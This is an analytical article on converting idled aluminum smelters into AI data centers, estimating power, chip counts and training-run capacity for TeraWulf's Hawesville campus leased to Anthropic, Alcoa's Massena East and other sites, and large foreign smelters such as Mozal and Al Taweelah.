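On the other side of the line, TeraWulf has to build almost everything before Anthropic can install servers, including new buildings, transformers, switchgear, cooling equipment and backup generators. It was still demolishing the smelter in August 2026. The contract limits how much the new equipment can distort the current, and Kenergy can require corrections if the campus draws power too inefficiently at maximum load.

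| Item | Who pays | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Site, including Century's stake | TeraWulf | $0.3 billion |
| Buildings and site infrastructure | TeraWulf | $3.5–4.0 billion |
| Servers and other computing equipment | Anthropic | about $10 billion |

The construction estimate of $9.5–10 million per MW dates from when TeraWulf was planning about 370 MW of IT power. At that rate, 401 MW would cost $3.8–4.0 billion. The Energy Mag's *Kentucky Clears 482 MW AI Power Deal for TeraWulf's Anthropic Campus* gives a later estimate of $4.0–4.5 billion. Even on the lower figures, the old smelter accounts for only about 2% of what the two companies expect to spend.

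The connection therefore mainly saved time. New sites can wait several years for grid studies, lines and equipment. TeraWulf had an approved contract for 482 MW less than seven months after buying the property, and it plans to finish the campus about two years after the purchase. Building a data center of this kind can take up to two years by itself, so the existing connection removed most of the usual wait before construction but didn't shorten construction itself. TeraWulf's operations chief, Nazar Khan, told Data Center Frontier that the cost of recreating the lines and substation today "would be enormous", but gave no figure.

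Transformers, high-voltage gear and chillers could still cause delays, because they have long supply chains and TeraWulf has to get them at the same time as many other developers. In March it arranged a $500 million bridge loan that it can use at Hawesville, but the loan would cover at most about a seventh of the estimated construction cost.

### Getting 401 MW of computing from 482 MW

The lease implies a ratio of gross to IT power of 482 ÷ 401, or 1.20, which matches Epoch AI's assumption for the largest cloud companies.

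TeraWulf's project in Abernathy, Texas, needs about 240 MW from the utility to support 168 MW of IT power. That ratio of 1.43 is much closer to the 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for other operators. TeraWulf owned 50.1% of the project and agreed to sell that share when it announced the Anthropic lease.

| Basis for the estimate | Gross-to-IT ratio | IT power from 482 MW |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 lease | 1.20 | 401 MW |
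| TeraWulf's June 2026 plan | 1.30 | 370 MW |
| Abernathy's ratio | 1.43 | 337 MW |

The lease added about 31 MW of IT power to the June plan without enlarging the connection. TeraWulf may have chosen more efficient cooling or a smaller power reserve. Abernathy's 240 MW could also include a larger safety margin, in which case the two sites' equipment may be more alike than the ratios suggest.

A ratio of 1.20 looks ambitious for this design. The campus will circulate coolant in a closed loop and use fans to release the heat outdoors, with no evaporative cooling towers. This saves water, but the 482 MW limit still applies on the hottest days. If the site needs more power than planned, TeraWulf will have to reduce the computing load at those times, ask Big Rivers for permission to exceed the limit, or install its own generation. The 401 MW is a contractual commitment and so a better guide than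 Abernathy's ratio, but nobody will know until 2028 whether the site can sustain it through a Kentucky summer.

### How many chips would fit

TeraWulf's energy plan does not specify which chips Anthropic will install. If Anthropic filled the site with GB200 racks, the steps would be:

- 401,000 kW ÷ 140 kW is about 2,860 racks.
- 2,860 racks × 72 is about 206,000 chips.
- At their rated 8-bit speed, those chips equal about 520,000 H100s.

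That leaves no power for networking outside the racks, so the ratios at existing data centers are more realistic:

| Chips | H100-equivalents per MW | H100-equivalents at 401 MW |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, as at Colossus 1 | 720 | 289,000 |
| Trainium 2, as at New Carlisle | 760 | 305,000 |
| Blackwell chips, as at Abilene | 1,180 | 473,000 |
| Chips two years newer than Abilene's | about 2,090 | about 840,000 |

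The last row is the most relevant to a campus that opens fully in early 2028, but it is also the least certain. It uses EPRI's lower rate of efficiency growth, 33% a year, because H100-equivalents already measure 8-bit speed.

If that projection is right, Hawesville will have more computing capacity than New Carlisle had in March 2026, with less than half the power. But Anthropic may install the first servers in 2027, before the newest chips are available in large numbers, so the finished campus could fall well short of 840,000.

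### Could it host a leading run?

Hawesville can't host a training run of any size today because it has no working data center. The table compares the finished campus with the three yardsticks, using both the leased IT power and the lower figure from Abernathy's ratio.

| Yardstick | IT power | Share that 401 MW would cover | Share that 337 MW would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run of 2026 | about 300 MW | 134% | 112% |
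| Largest site, November 2026 | about 1,000 MW | 40% | 34% |
| Largest run of 2028 | 770–1,540 MW | 26–52% | 22–44% |

The finished campus would be large enough for a 300 MW run even at Abernathy's ratio. If that run took 100 days, a developer with 401 MW of the same kind of chips could finish it in about 75. But the estimate for a current run goes up to 500 MW, and Hawesville would need about 125 days to do the work of a 100-day run at that level.

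The larger problem is the opening date. Until late December 2025, 401 MW would have matched the largest AI data center in the world. Hawesville is due to reach that capacity in early 2028. By then, Meta's Hyperion campus should have about four times as much power if it keeps to schedule, and frontier training runs that year will probably need about two to four times what Hawesville can supply.

A developer could make up part of the difference by training for longer. At the low end of the forecast, 770 MW, a 150-day run would take about 290 days at Hawesville with the same chips, a month longer than Epoch AI's limit of 8.6 months. At the high end, it would take about 19 months.

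The campus might be just large enough in one case. At the slowest growth rate in EPRI's range, the largest run at the start of 2028 would need about 650 MW of IT power, and stretching that run to 8.6 months would reduce this to about 380 MW. Anthropic would have to give the whole campus to one model for most of a year, and the campus's 401 MW would leave very little margin.

Calculating in FLOP gives a similar answer. At 40% utilization, 840,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 5.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That is 11 times the estimate for Grok 4 and over four times the LessWrong commenter's worked example of a 2026 frontier model. But if the largest runs grow by a factor of 4.2 to 5 each year, starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, they will reach 1.8–2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP by January 2028. Hawesville could perform between a fifth and a third of that in 100 days.

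All of this assumes that Anthropic wants to use the site for training. Neither TeraWulf's filings nor its public description of the lease specifies whether Anthropic will use the campus to train models or to answer users' requests. Having a single tenant makes one large training run easier to arrange, but it would suit serving Claude to users at scale just as well.

Anthropic's other options suggest that its largest run will happen elsewhere. It already uses New Carlisle, which has more than twice Hawesville's planned IT power, and it shares Colossus 2 with other companies. It has also announced $50 billion of data centers in Texas and New York with the developer Fluidstack. Unless those larger sites are busy with other work, Hawesville seems more useful for smaller models, experiments and customer requests, or as one part of a run spread over several campuses.

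## Massena East and the other closed American smelters

TeraWulf can move quickly at Hawesville because the smelter's whole 482 MW connection was still there when it bought the site. Less may be available at Massena East, a former Alcoa smelter on the St. Lawrence River in upstate New York. The existing facilities there can use up to 435 MW, and a bitcoin company has asked for another 200 MW, according to 凤凰网's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Bloomberg report. But the company's own planning application gives a much lower figure for the equipment on the site today.

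### Who is buying Massena East

The smelter dates from 1958. Alcoa closed one of its potlines in 2013 and the last two in 2014. Part of the plant has housed a bitcoin mine since 2018. New York Digital Investment Group (NYDIG), a financial and data center company, now runs the mine and has bought more than $250 million of power for it.

Alcoa has agreed to sell parts of the site for data center development for up to $315 million, according to an October report (Moadel, *Alcoa Gains 8%, United States Antimony Jumps 10% After Alcoa's Q3 Beat*, 2026). Alcoa did not name the buyer, but it is almost certainly NYDIG or an affiliate. In April, Alcoa's chief executive, Bill Oplinger, said the company was "close to a deal with NYDIG" for the site (Bloomberg Law, *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site to Bitcoin Miner*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, NYDIG had asked the town for permission to divide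 the land and build on it (NYDIG, *Application for Site Plan Review and Minor Subdivision Approval*, 2026).

Under that plan NYDIG would put three new buildings on about 865 acres of forest, grassland and wetland. Alcoa would keep the other 510 acres, which include the old smelter and all six of its cleanup areas. NYDIG would shut down the bitcoin mine. The data center would therefore stand beside the smelter and reuse little of it except its location on the grid.

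If NYDIG builds the full 635 MW, $315 million works out to about $500,000 per megawatt. On 435 MW it would be about $720,000. TeraWulf paid $200 million in cash for Hawesville, where the connection already existed. That is about $415,000 per megawatt, or about $630,000 counting Century's stake and transaction costs. In cash terms, Alcoa's price looks high for a site where the buyer still has to build most of the supply. This may be because the price is "up to" $315 million. In December 2025 Alcoa's finance chief, Molly Beerman, described a smelter sale that might bring cash at the start, a stream of payments and more cash at the end, according to the transcript of Alcoa's *Citi 2025 Basic Materials Conference* (2025). Beerman expected that sale to be the company's first, so it was probably this one.

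### Where the 435 MW comes from

The last two potlines could make 84,000 tonnes a year. At 15 to 16 MWh per tonne, they would have drawn 144 to 153 MW. A 435 MW connection would be unusual for a smelter of that size, and this smelter apparently doesn't have one.

NYDIG told the town that the existing equipment supports a load of 172 megavolt-amperes (MVA). That rating includes current that does no useful work, so the equipment can deliver at most 172 MW, which is close to what two potlines would draw. If all three potlines were the same size, the complete smelter made 126,000 tonnes a year and drew 216 to 230 MW, still only about half of 435 MW.

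Massena West, the smelter next door that Alcoa still runs, is a good check on the formula. It can make 130,000 tonnes a year, according to RTTNews' *Alcoa secures 10 year renewable energy contract*, for which the formula gives 223 to 237 MW. The plant's new contract with the New York Power Authority, the state's public power company, is for 240 MW (Alcoa, 2025).

The 435 MW figure matches a substation NYDIG has yet to build. It would have three main transformers and a spare, each rated at up to 200 MVA, and would replace equipment from 1958. Adding the 200 MW request gives the 635 MW in the application. Bloomberg's figure may instead describe power NYDIG has already arranged to receive. If so, that power is approved, but most of it could not yet reach the site.

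Records of requests to the state's grid operator are consistent with this. InfraSure's *Massena Development LLC Power Allocation (NYISO-1751)* lists 200 MW for a NYDIG affiliate, in the queue since October 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *New York Data Center Records* lists another affiliate's project, North Country Data Center, as proposed, at 100 to 250 MW. If that project is near the top of its range, it and the existing 172 MVA would account for nearly all of the 435 MW.

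The three planned buildings have capacities of 160, 160 and 128 MW, or 448 MW in total. If those figures are IT power, the campus has a gross-to-IT ratio of 1.42, almost the same as at TeraWulf's Abernathy project. The table applies that ratio to each stage.

| Stage at Massena East | Gross power | IT power | Share of a 300 MW run | Share of the 2028 yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing substation | up to 172 MW | 121 MW | 40% | 8–16% |
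| New substation | 435 MW | 307 MW | 102% | 20–40% |
| Full campus | 635 MW | 448 MW | 149% | 29–58% |

The old substation could just about power a current leading training run if the developer stretched the run to the 8.6-month limit, which would require about 115 MW. The new substation could power the same run over the usual 100 days, with almost no capacity to spare. NYDIG also plans to install 316 diesel generators, which suggests it expects customers who need steadier power than a bitcoin mine does.

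### A moratorium and a busy dam

In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul paused state permits for data centers that use 50 MW or more (Misdary, 2026, *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*). A 635 MW campus is far above that threshold. But a pause can end, and Alcoa found a buyer anyway, so *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026), from the opinionated gas-industry newsletter Marcellus Drilling News, goes too far in concluding that Alcoa is selling land that New York has made it illegal to develop. According to the newsletter, the pause will last at least a year. If NYDIG has to wait until July 2027 for permits and then needs up to two years for construction, the campus might not open until 2029.

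The town has been more receptive to the project. In September its board voted 3–2 against a six-month moratorium of its own, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026). A group from the neighboring Mohawk community of Akwesasne leads the opposition. The board was still hearing from residents at a meeting in early December, which North Country Now's *Data center proposal finds moderate support at Town of Massena* describes as friendlier in tone.

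Much of the campus's electricity would probably have to come from elsewhere on the grid, even though NYDIG's plan relies on Power Authority lines that connect to the Moses-Saunders dam on the St. Lawrence. The full campus would use roughly 70% of the power produced at the dam, according to New York Almanack, which implies that the dam produces about 900 MW. Massena West has a contract for 240 MW. Together, the campus and Massena West would take 875 MW, nearly all of the dam's output.

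### Alcoa's ten sites

Massena East is one of ten American sites that Alcoa is trying to sell. The company hopes to raise $500 million to $1 billion from them by 2030, and Massena East could bring in a third to two-thirds of that. Ritenbaugh reports in *Alcoa courts data center industry* that in February 2026 Oplinger expected the first sale by the end of June and thought two more could "quickly follow". The first agreement came in October.

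Bloomberg Law describes all ten sites as former smelters, but only five were aluminum smelters when they shut: Massena East; Wenatchee and Longview in Washington State; Badin in North Carolina; and a plant in Alcoa, Tennessee. A sixth site, at Addy in Washington, smelted magnesium and also made silicon until 2001.

Point Comfort, in Texas, opened as an aluminum smelter in 1950 but later became a refinery, which extracts alumina from ore. Refining uses mostly heat and needs far less electricity per tonne than smelting. A refinery disposed of its waste at Sherwin Copano, also in Texas. Fort Meade, in Florida, made aluminum fluoride, a chemical that smelters use. Bell also lists a site in Arkansas but does not describe it.

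Beerman told investors that most of the ten still have electrical infrastructure that would appeal to a data center builder, but that could mean anything from a live substation to a few transmission towers. Some sites clearly have little left. Alcoa finished demolishing Badin in 2012, and Longview is now used mainly for storage. In December 2025 Alcoa was actively working on only "a handful" of the sites. Beerman said the company was concentrating on those nearest to ready because data center developers want power by 2028.

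### Land without power: Wenatchee and Tennessee

The Wenatchee smelter once had some of the best access to cheap electricity of any American smelter. Its owner, Alcoa, could draw on 26% of the output of two hydroelectric projects belonging to the local public utility, Chelan. Alcoa stopped the plant in 2015 anyway, because aluminum prices had fallen and a restart would have needed more capital.

The smelter's share of the hydropower came from a contract with the utility, Chelan, so it does not automatically pass to whoever buys the land. A data center developer would have to persuade Chelan to supply a large new customer, and Chelan can offer the same power to anyone its lines can reach. Beerman said Alcoa's West Coast smelters closed because they "could not get the power".

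An Alcoa subsidiary owned and ran four dams on the Little Tennessee and Cheoah rivers to supply the company's Tennessee smelter. They had about 366 MW of generating capacity and dedicated high-voltage lines to the plant. The smelter needed 498 to 532 MW to make its full 291,000 tonnes a year, so even at full output the dams covered less than three-quarters of that demand. Alcoa bought the rest from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, partly on interruptible terms and at much higher cost. Both potlines shut in 2010.

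Alcoa has listed the smelter land for sale, but not the dams. A data center there would probably have to get all its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplied only part of the smelter's. So the 500 MW the plant used to draw is a poor guide to how much power a new owner could get.

### Intalco, Eastalco and New Madrid

Three other closed smelters are not on Alcoa's list. Intalco, in Washington State, could make 279,000 tonnes a year, which implies a load of 478 to 510 MW, slightly more than Hawesville's. Alcoa stopped it in 2020 and closed it permanently in 2023. It lacked affordable electricity and would have needed heavy investment to restart. AltaGas, a Canadian energy company, has acquired the right to develop about 1,600 acres there, including the utility and transport infrastructure. The site is still connected to the grid, but that does not show how many megawatts it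 could draw today.

Eastalco, in Maryland, closed in 2010. Alcoa cleared and cleaned up the land, then sold all 2,100 acres in 2021 for $100 million, or about $48,000 an acre, to a joint venture of the developer Quantum Loophole and the investment firm TPG. Alcoa announced at the time that Quantum Loophole would build a data center community there. The price at Massena East could reach $364,000 an acre if the sale covers the 865 acres in NYDIG's plan. Location accounts for some of the difference, but the Massena East buyer is probably also paying for a chance at several hundred megawatts of power.

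New Madrid, in Missouri, has been idle only since January 2024, so it most resembles Hawesville when TeraWulf found it. Bell reports that the industry considered the smelter technically able to restart and that its electricity cost much less than Hawesville's. Its owners had trouble with power suppliers for years. Noranda, a former owner, sought relief from the rates of the local utility, Ameren, and later went bankrupt. The next owner, Magnitude 7 Metals, bought power from a cooperative instead but could not renew the contract on suitable terms. A data center could afford to pay the cooperative more, if the cooperative still has that power available.

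In the table, loads marked "derived" come from the tonnage formula at 15 to 16 MWh per tonne. "Documented" figures come from companies or Bell. A dash means that Bell gives no figure, or that the site was not an aluminum smelter when it shut.

| Site | What it was | Tonnes a year | Load (derived) | Power supply (documented) | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massena East, New York | Smelter, closed 2014 | 84,000 in its last two potlines | 144–153 MW | 172 MVA now, 435 MW substation planned | Bitcoin mine; sale of part agreed |
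| Alcoa, Tennessee | Smelter, stopped 2010 | 291,000 | 498–532 MW | Formerly 366 MW of dams, plus purchases | For sale |
| Wenatchee, Washington | Smelter, stopped 2015 | — | — | Formerly 26% of two hydro projects | For sale |
| Longview, Washington | Smelter and cable mill | — | — | — | Storage; for sale |
| Badin, North Carolina | Smelter, closed 2010 | — | — | — | Demolished; for sale |
| Addy, Washington | Magnesium smelter, stopped 2001 | — | — | — | For sale |
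| Point Comfort, Texas | Alumina refinery, closed 2019 | — | — | — | Demolition and cleanup; for sale |
| Sherwin Copano, Texas | Refinery waste area | — | — | — | For sale |
| Fort Meade, Florida | Aluminum fluoride plant, stopped 2001 | — | — | — | For sale |
| Arkansas | Not described | — | — | — | For sale |
| Intalco, Washington | Smelter, closed 2023 | 279,000 | 478–510 MW | Grid-connected, capacity not given | AltaGas has development rights |
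| Eastalco, Maryland | Smelter, closed 2010 | — | — | — | Sold for data centers, 2021 |
| New Madrid, Missouri | Smelter, stopped 2024 | — | — | — | Idle |

Only Tennessee and Intalco had an estimated load above the 390 MW of gross power that a current leading run needs. At a PUE of 1.3, Tennessee's old load would support 383 to 409 MW of IT power and Intalco's 367 to 392 MW. Neither site has a documented connection or power contract of that size today.

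The sizes of the smelters without a tonnage figure are unknown, but the average American smelter was too small to power a 300 MW run at full speed. S&P Global (2026) counts 25 working smelters in 2000, which together made 3.7 million tonnes. That is an average of 148,000 tonnes each, which requires 253 to 270 MW. At a PUE of 1.3, such a smelter would support about 200 MW of IT power, so the developer would have to extend the run to about 150 days.

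Matt Meenan of the Aluminum Association, a trade group, told S&P Global that a single smelter needs about 11 million MWh a year. That is an average of 1,256 MW, enough for a plant making around 700,000 tonnes of aluminum a year. Tennessee, the largest closed smelter in the table, was well under half that size.

### Why the power goes to computing

An owner with a working grid connection could make aluminum again, but a data center can pay far more for the electricity. Alcoa's finance chief says the company looks for $30 to $40 per MWh for its smelters, while data centers pay more than $100. SAFE, an energy policy group that wants more American metal production, calculates that a new American smelter needs electricity at about $40 per MWh for decades to compete with foreign producers, while a data center can still operate at about $115, 凤凰网 reports.

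Data centers do not always have to pay that much. TeraWulf's own estimates imply about $60 per MWh at Hawesville. But even that would be hard on a smelter. At 15 to 16 MWh per tonne, its electricity would cost:

| Price per MWh | Electricity per tonne of aluminum |
|---|---|
| $30 | $450–480 |
| $40 | $600–640 |
| $60 | $900–960 |
| $100 | $1,500–1,600 |
| $115 | $1,725–1,840 |

A data center is less sensitive to electricity prices than a smelter because its computers cost so much more than its power. The Hawesville data center should use about 3.8 million MWh a year, nearly the same as a 250,000-tonne smelter. Raising the price from $40 to $100 per MWh would add about $228 million a year to either plant's power bill, which for the smelter is more than $900 per tonne of aluminum.

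At Hawesville, Anthropic is expected to spend about $10 billion on servers and pay an average of $950 million a year in rent. If the servers last five years, servers and rent would total almost $3 billion a year. Electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour would bring the total to about $3.1 billion, and electricity at $100 would bring it to about $3.3 billion, which is 7% more. A developer would accept that increase to open a few months earlier.

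Tariffs might let a smelter that still has its pots and workers make money even if it pays as much for electricity as data centers do, at least for now. American aluminum buyers pay a regional premium on top of the world price, and by January 2026 the 50% import tariff had helped push that premium to 96.8 cents a pound, or about $2,130 a tonne. S&P Global reports that it had nearly quadrupled in a year. The increase, roughly $1,600 a tonne, is more than enough to cover the extra cost of electricity at $100 per MWh.

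Owners don't expect profits under the tariffs to last long enough to justify a restart. Alcoa has 50,000 tonnes of idle capacity at its Warrick smelter in Indiana. Beerman described Warrick as very profitable under the tariffs, but said that restarting the idle capacity would be very expensive and take one to two years, by which time tariff policy could have changed. Restarting a closed smelter would take even more work. Selling the site brings in money sooner and leaves the buyer with the risk of finding power.

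Smelters have kept their electricity where a public utility wanted them to stay. Massena West's contract runs for ten years from April 2026, with two possible five-year extensions, and Alcoa is spending about $60 million on the plant. Beerman attributes the contract to the smelter's importance to local jobs and to strong political support. In South Carolina, the state-owned utility Santee Cooper extended the power agreement for Century's Mt. Holly smelter through 2031, and Century is now preparing to restart idle capacity there, Ritenbaugh reports. A data center developer might have outbid both smelters, but neither utility auctioned the power.

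## The largest idled smelters outside the United States

American smelters are small by world standards. The average one in 2000 made 148,000 tonnes a year, and the largest smelters in the Middle East can make ten times that. A smelter that large uses enough electricity to run a data center bigger than any now operating. War, drought and failed power negotiations stopped foreign smelters in 2026, including some very large ones. Mozal, in Mozambique, seems to be the only one that used close to a gigawatt and has no restart under way.

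### Mozal's 950 MW

South32 shut down the Mozal aluminium smelter on March 15, 2026, according to its *Mozal Aluminium Placed on Care & Maintenance* (2026). "Care and maintenance" means that a small staff keeps the equipment ready for a possible restart, so Mozal is curtailed rather than closed. South32, an Australian mining company, owns 63.7% of the smelter. South Africa's state-owned Industrial Development Corporation owns 32.4% and the Mozambican government owns 3.9%, according to Business Day's *South32 puts Mozal Aluminium on care and maintenance amid power woes* (2026).

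South32's Mozal smelter in Mozambique needs around 950 MW, according to allAfrica's *South32 Recorded Costs of 117 Million Dollars As Result of Mozal Shutdown* (2026), or about 940 MW of continuous power, according to Mining Weekly's *South32 Mozambique smelter pause threatens jobs, Eskom earnings*.

*South32 waiting for IDC to play hand in Mozal sale* (McKay, 2026) describes a smelter of 370,000 tonnes a year, but that is probably only South32's 63.7% share, which would put the whole plant at 581,000 tonnes. At the 15 to 16 MWh per tonne of the old American plants, the whole plant would draw 995 to 1,060 MW, while 370,000 tonnes would take only 630 to 680 MW. The reported 950 MW works out to 14.3 MWh per tonne for the whole plant, slightly better than the American plants.

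A production forecast supports the larger capacity figure. South32 (2025) expected its share of Mozal's output to be about 240,000 tonnes in the financial year ending June 2026, or 377,000 tonnes for the whole plant, even though it expected the smelter to stop in March. A smelter with a capacity of 370,000 tonnes a year could not have made that much in eight and a half months.

At a PUE of 1.3, 950 MW of gross power leaves about 730 MW for IT equipment. That is more than twice what a leading run probably uses today, and almost three-quarters of the capacity of the largest AI data center. With Blackwell chips like those at Abilene, the site could hold the equivalent of about 860,000 H100s, compared with 1.1 million at Colossus 2 in mid-2026.

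Mozal could supply nearly 770 MW, the low end of the 2028 forecast. A training run that needs 770 MW for 150 days would take about 158 days there. If the developer extended the run to the 8.6-month limit, Mozal could power as much computation as a 150-day run at nearly 1,280 MW, about two-thirds of the way up the forecast range.

### Who can use Mozal's electricity now

Mozal bought its power from Eskom, South Africa's state utility, and much of it came from the Cahora Bassa dam in Mozambique. The supply contract ended in March 2026. South32 had spent six years in talks with the dam's operator, Hidroeléctrica de Cahora Bassa, according to *South32 mothballs Mozal smelter after failing to secure affordable power*.

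A buyer of the smelter would therefore get no electricity with it. The power has gone back to Eskom and HCB, which can sell it to anyone their lines reach. Eskom has lost a very large customer and has good reason to want another. Mozambique may have other plans, because Mozal used nearly half of the country's electricity, according to AT News' *South32 to Halt Mozal Aluminium Operations in 2026 Over Power Supply Uncertainty*. Promising that much power to a single foreign company for 15 or 20 years would be a hard political decision.

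South32 said that it could not get electricity that was both "sufficient and affordable". A data center could probably afford the electricity, since AI developers can pay two or three times what a smelter can, but paying more would not quickly increase the supply. Mining Weekly reports that drought has constrained Mozambique's hydropower, and a data center running at Mozal's full load would need 8.3 million MWh every year, including dry years. Eskom might make up the shortfall from its own power stations, but the developer would need that in the contract.

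The owners could also sell the plant to someone who wants to make aluminum. McKay reports that by July 2026 South32 had decided to sell and was waiting for firm proposals from the minority shareholders. Diarra (2026) reports in *South32 Alcoa Sale Skips Mozambique Smelter* that South32's much larger deal with Alcoa, worth up to $5.6 billion, excludes Mozal. South32's shareholders approved that deal in October. Creamer (2026) reports in *Alcoa is well positioned to operate South Africa's Hillside Aluminium, says Pillay* that Alcoa, which is already trying to sell ten idle American sites, will also get the property of the idled Bayside smelter in South Africa through the deal.

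High aluminum prices make a restart more attractive than when South32 gave up on the power talks. Aluminum averaged $3,382 a tonne in London in the first half of 2026, up from $2,538 a year earlier, according to EGA (2026), the Emirati aluminum company. At 15 to 16 MWh per tonne, the $844 increase would cover an extra $53 to $56 per MWh of electricity.

However, South32 has been winding down the plant since August 2025, when it stopped replacing worn pot linings. It stopped buying raw materials in December. Its chief executive, Graham Kerr, told Business Day that "it takes a huge amount of money to restart operations".

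South32 can afford to keep Mozal until it gets a good offer. It expects to spend about $5 million a year on upkeep, or roughly $5,300 per megawatt of load. TeraWulf paid over a hundred times as much per megawatt for Hawesville. No data center developer appears to have made a public offer for Mozal.

If a developer did buy Mozal and construction took two years, the campus would open around the beginning of 2029. EPRI's growth rates imply that the largest run will need 1.9 to 5.7 GW of gross power by then, so Mozal's 950 MW would cover a sixth to a half of that. The site would have to open well before 2029 to host a leading run at full speed.

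### Al Taweelah: 2,600 MW, but only for a few months

The Al Taweelah smelter in Abu Dhabi, owned by Emirates Global Aluminium (EGA), can make 1.5 million tonnes of aluminum a year (Daly, 2026, *EGA says its Al Taweelah aluminum smelter running at 18%*). Production stopped entirely on March 28, 2026, when Iran attacked the surrounding industrial zone with missiles and drones. The smelter lost power, and molten metal solidified in the potlines (SMM, 2026, *EGA Al Taweelah Smelter to Take Up to 12 Months*).

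The tonnage formula gives a load of 2,570 to 2,740 MW. EGA's new electricity contracts provide 23 million MWh a year, according to the Abu Dhabi energy company TAQA (2025), which is an average of about 2,630 MW and within that range. At a PUE of 1.3, this would support roughly 2,000 MW of IT power, twice that of the largest AI data center and more than the top of the 2028 forecast.

On size alone, Al Taweelah was the best candidate anywhere in April 2026, but EGA still needed the power. It restarted the first of the smelter's 1,262 pots on May 26 and had 315 running by late August, according to Reuters' *EGA restarts quarter of Al Taweelah smelter after Iran attack* (2026). By December 1 the restoration had reached 75%, according to Jain's *EGA restarts first Al Taweelah potline as smelter restoration reaches 75%* (2026). EGA aims to return to full capacity in the first quarter of 2027.

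If the 75% refers to pots, EGA restarted about 630 of them between late August and December, a rate of six or seven a day. At that pace it would finish the restart in the second half of January.

The unrestored quarter of the smelter still represents about 660 MW, more than Hawesville's entire connection. A data center developer could not have used any of it, because the whole outage will last about a year at most and a large data center takes up to two years to build. The energy supply is also returning only as the pots restart. EGA said in August that it expected more gas and electricity to become available in line with the needs of the restart.

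EGA had a strong financial reason to repair Al Taweelah. The repairs should cost about $400 million. At the average price for the first half of 2026, a full year's output would sell for about $5.1 billion, so about four weeks of sales would equal the repair cost. Even with the plant down, the company's adjusted operating earnings for that half rose 11%, partly because aluminum had become so expensive. An owner in that position won't sell its power connection to a data center unless the offer is exceptionally high.

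The attack may also have damaged the site's power supply, which could have left the smelter both idle and short of electricity. ChemAnalyst's *Emirates Global Aluminium Reports Record Aluminium Sales Despite Guinea Losses* lists the power plant among the damaged facilities, but it is a secondhand report, and EGA had restored basic utilities by August.

The risk of another attack would also matter to a developer. At Hawesville's expected cost per megawatt, enough servers to use 2,000 MW would cost about $50 billion, and they would be in an area that missiles hit this year.

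### What changes when a smelter owns its power station

Hawesville and Mozal bought their electricity, so both became vulnerable when they could not get it at a price they could pay. Al Taweelah has a 3.1 GW gas-fired power station on site. When a plant has its own power station, the size of its grid connection is a poor guide to how much power the site can use. Until an expansion due in 2027, the link from Abu Dhabi's main grid to EGA's sites can carry only 640 MVA (at most 640 MW), a quarter of the smelter's load.

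A data center developer who bought an idle smelter together with its power station could avoid the long wait for a grid connection and wouldn't need a utility to agree to supply hundreds of megawatts. The developer would still need fuel, and would also have to provide backup power, because turbines break down and need maintenance, and a site with a weak grid link may have nothing else to keep the computers running.

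The generators also have value without the smelter. EGA agreed in November 2025 to sell its Al Taweelah power and water plants for $1.9 billion to TAQA and DUBAL Holding, an investment arm of the Dubai government. Once the sale closes, the Emirates Water and Electricity Company, which buys all of Abu Dhabi's power, will buy the station's output until 2049 and sell electricity back to EGA for 24 years. The sale had not closed as of August 2026.

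The price, which includes the desalination equipment, works out to about $610,000 per megawatt of generating capacity. TeraWulf paid slightly more per megawatt for Hawesville, which came with no generation. The comparison is rough, because Al Taweelah's new owners are committed to a single buyer for decades, while TeraWulf can lease its campus to anyone. Still, it suggests how much extra an AI developer will pay for a grid connection in a country where it wants to build.

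After the sale, EGA will be an ordinary customer, though the largest on the Abu Dhabi grid. TAQA is increasing the grid link to 3,360 MVA. If the smelter later closed, it would leave a connection about seven times the size of Hawesville's, and the government-owned utility would decide who got the power.

EGA, meanwhile, has to buy power for the smelter it is planning with Century in Oklahoma. EGA owns 60% of the project, which would need about 1,300 MW to produce 750,000 tonnes a year. In August the partners still had no long-term power contract, according to Daly.

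### Bahrain's three idle lines

Aluminium Bahrain (Alba) is closer to an idled site in the usual sense, because it cut production by choice and in an orderly way. In March 2026 it shut three of its six lines to protect the rest of the business while the war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Arab News' *Bahrain's aluminum producer Alba shuts down 3 smelting lines* (2026). The three lines made up 19% of its capacity of 1.6 million tonnes a year.

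That is 304,000 tonnes, which would need 520 to 555 MW by the formula. At a PUE of 1.3, the idle lines' electricity would support 400 to 430 MW of IT power, about the same as Anthropic's lease at Hawesville and enough for a leading training run today.

Alba generates its own electricity. Its newest station, Power Station 5, had three gas-fired blocks totaling 1,800 MW when Power Technology described plans for a fourth of 681 MW. One existing block produces about 597 MW, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Aluminium Bahrain (ALBA) power station*. That block alone could supply about 460 MW of IT power, enough for a leading training run, but the run would stop whenever the block did.

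These stations have less spare power than they appear to. At full production the smelter needs 2,740 to 2,920 MW, more than Power Station 5 could supply even with its fourth block, so Alba also depends on its older stations. The three idle lines free slightly less than one block's output. Alba could keep that capacity in reserve for the lines still running, or turn off its least efficient turbines.

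Alba would have to give up the idle lines permanently to host a data center. It said it stopped them because trade was disrupted, so it will probably want to restart them when shipping recovers. The war also disrupted the region's energy supplies, which makes it harder to rely on the gas.

### Tomago, Grundartangi and Europe

Tomago, in New South Wales, Australia, is about the same size as Mozal. It can make around 590,000 tonnes a year and draws about 950 MW. It was still running at the end of 2025, on an electricity contract that lasts until the end of 2028. In October 2025 its main owner, Rio Tinto, warned that the smelter might have to close when the contract ran out. The Australian government responded in December with a plan to keep it supplied.

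If that plan fails, Tomago could become another idled site of nearly a gigawatt, but probably not before 2029. A new data center there would then open around 2031, or sooner if the developer could build beside the working smelter. If EPRI's forecast is even roughly right, 730 MW of IT power will be far too little for a leading run by 2031.

Century's Grundartangi smelter in Iceland can make about 320,000 tonnes a year. In October 2025 an electrical failure stopped one of its two potlines and cut output by around two-thirds. The lost production corresponds to 365 to 390 MW, enough for 280 to 300 MW of IT power, which is almost exactly the current-run yardstick. Like the owner of Al Taweelah, Century had broken equipment but still wanted the electricity, and it planned to restart the line during 2026.

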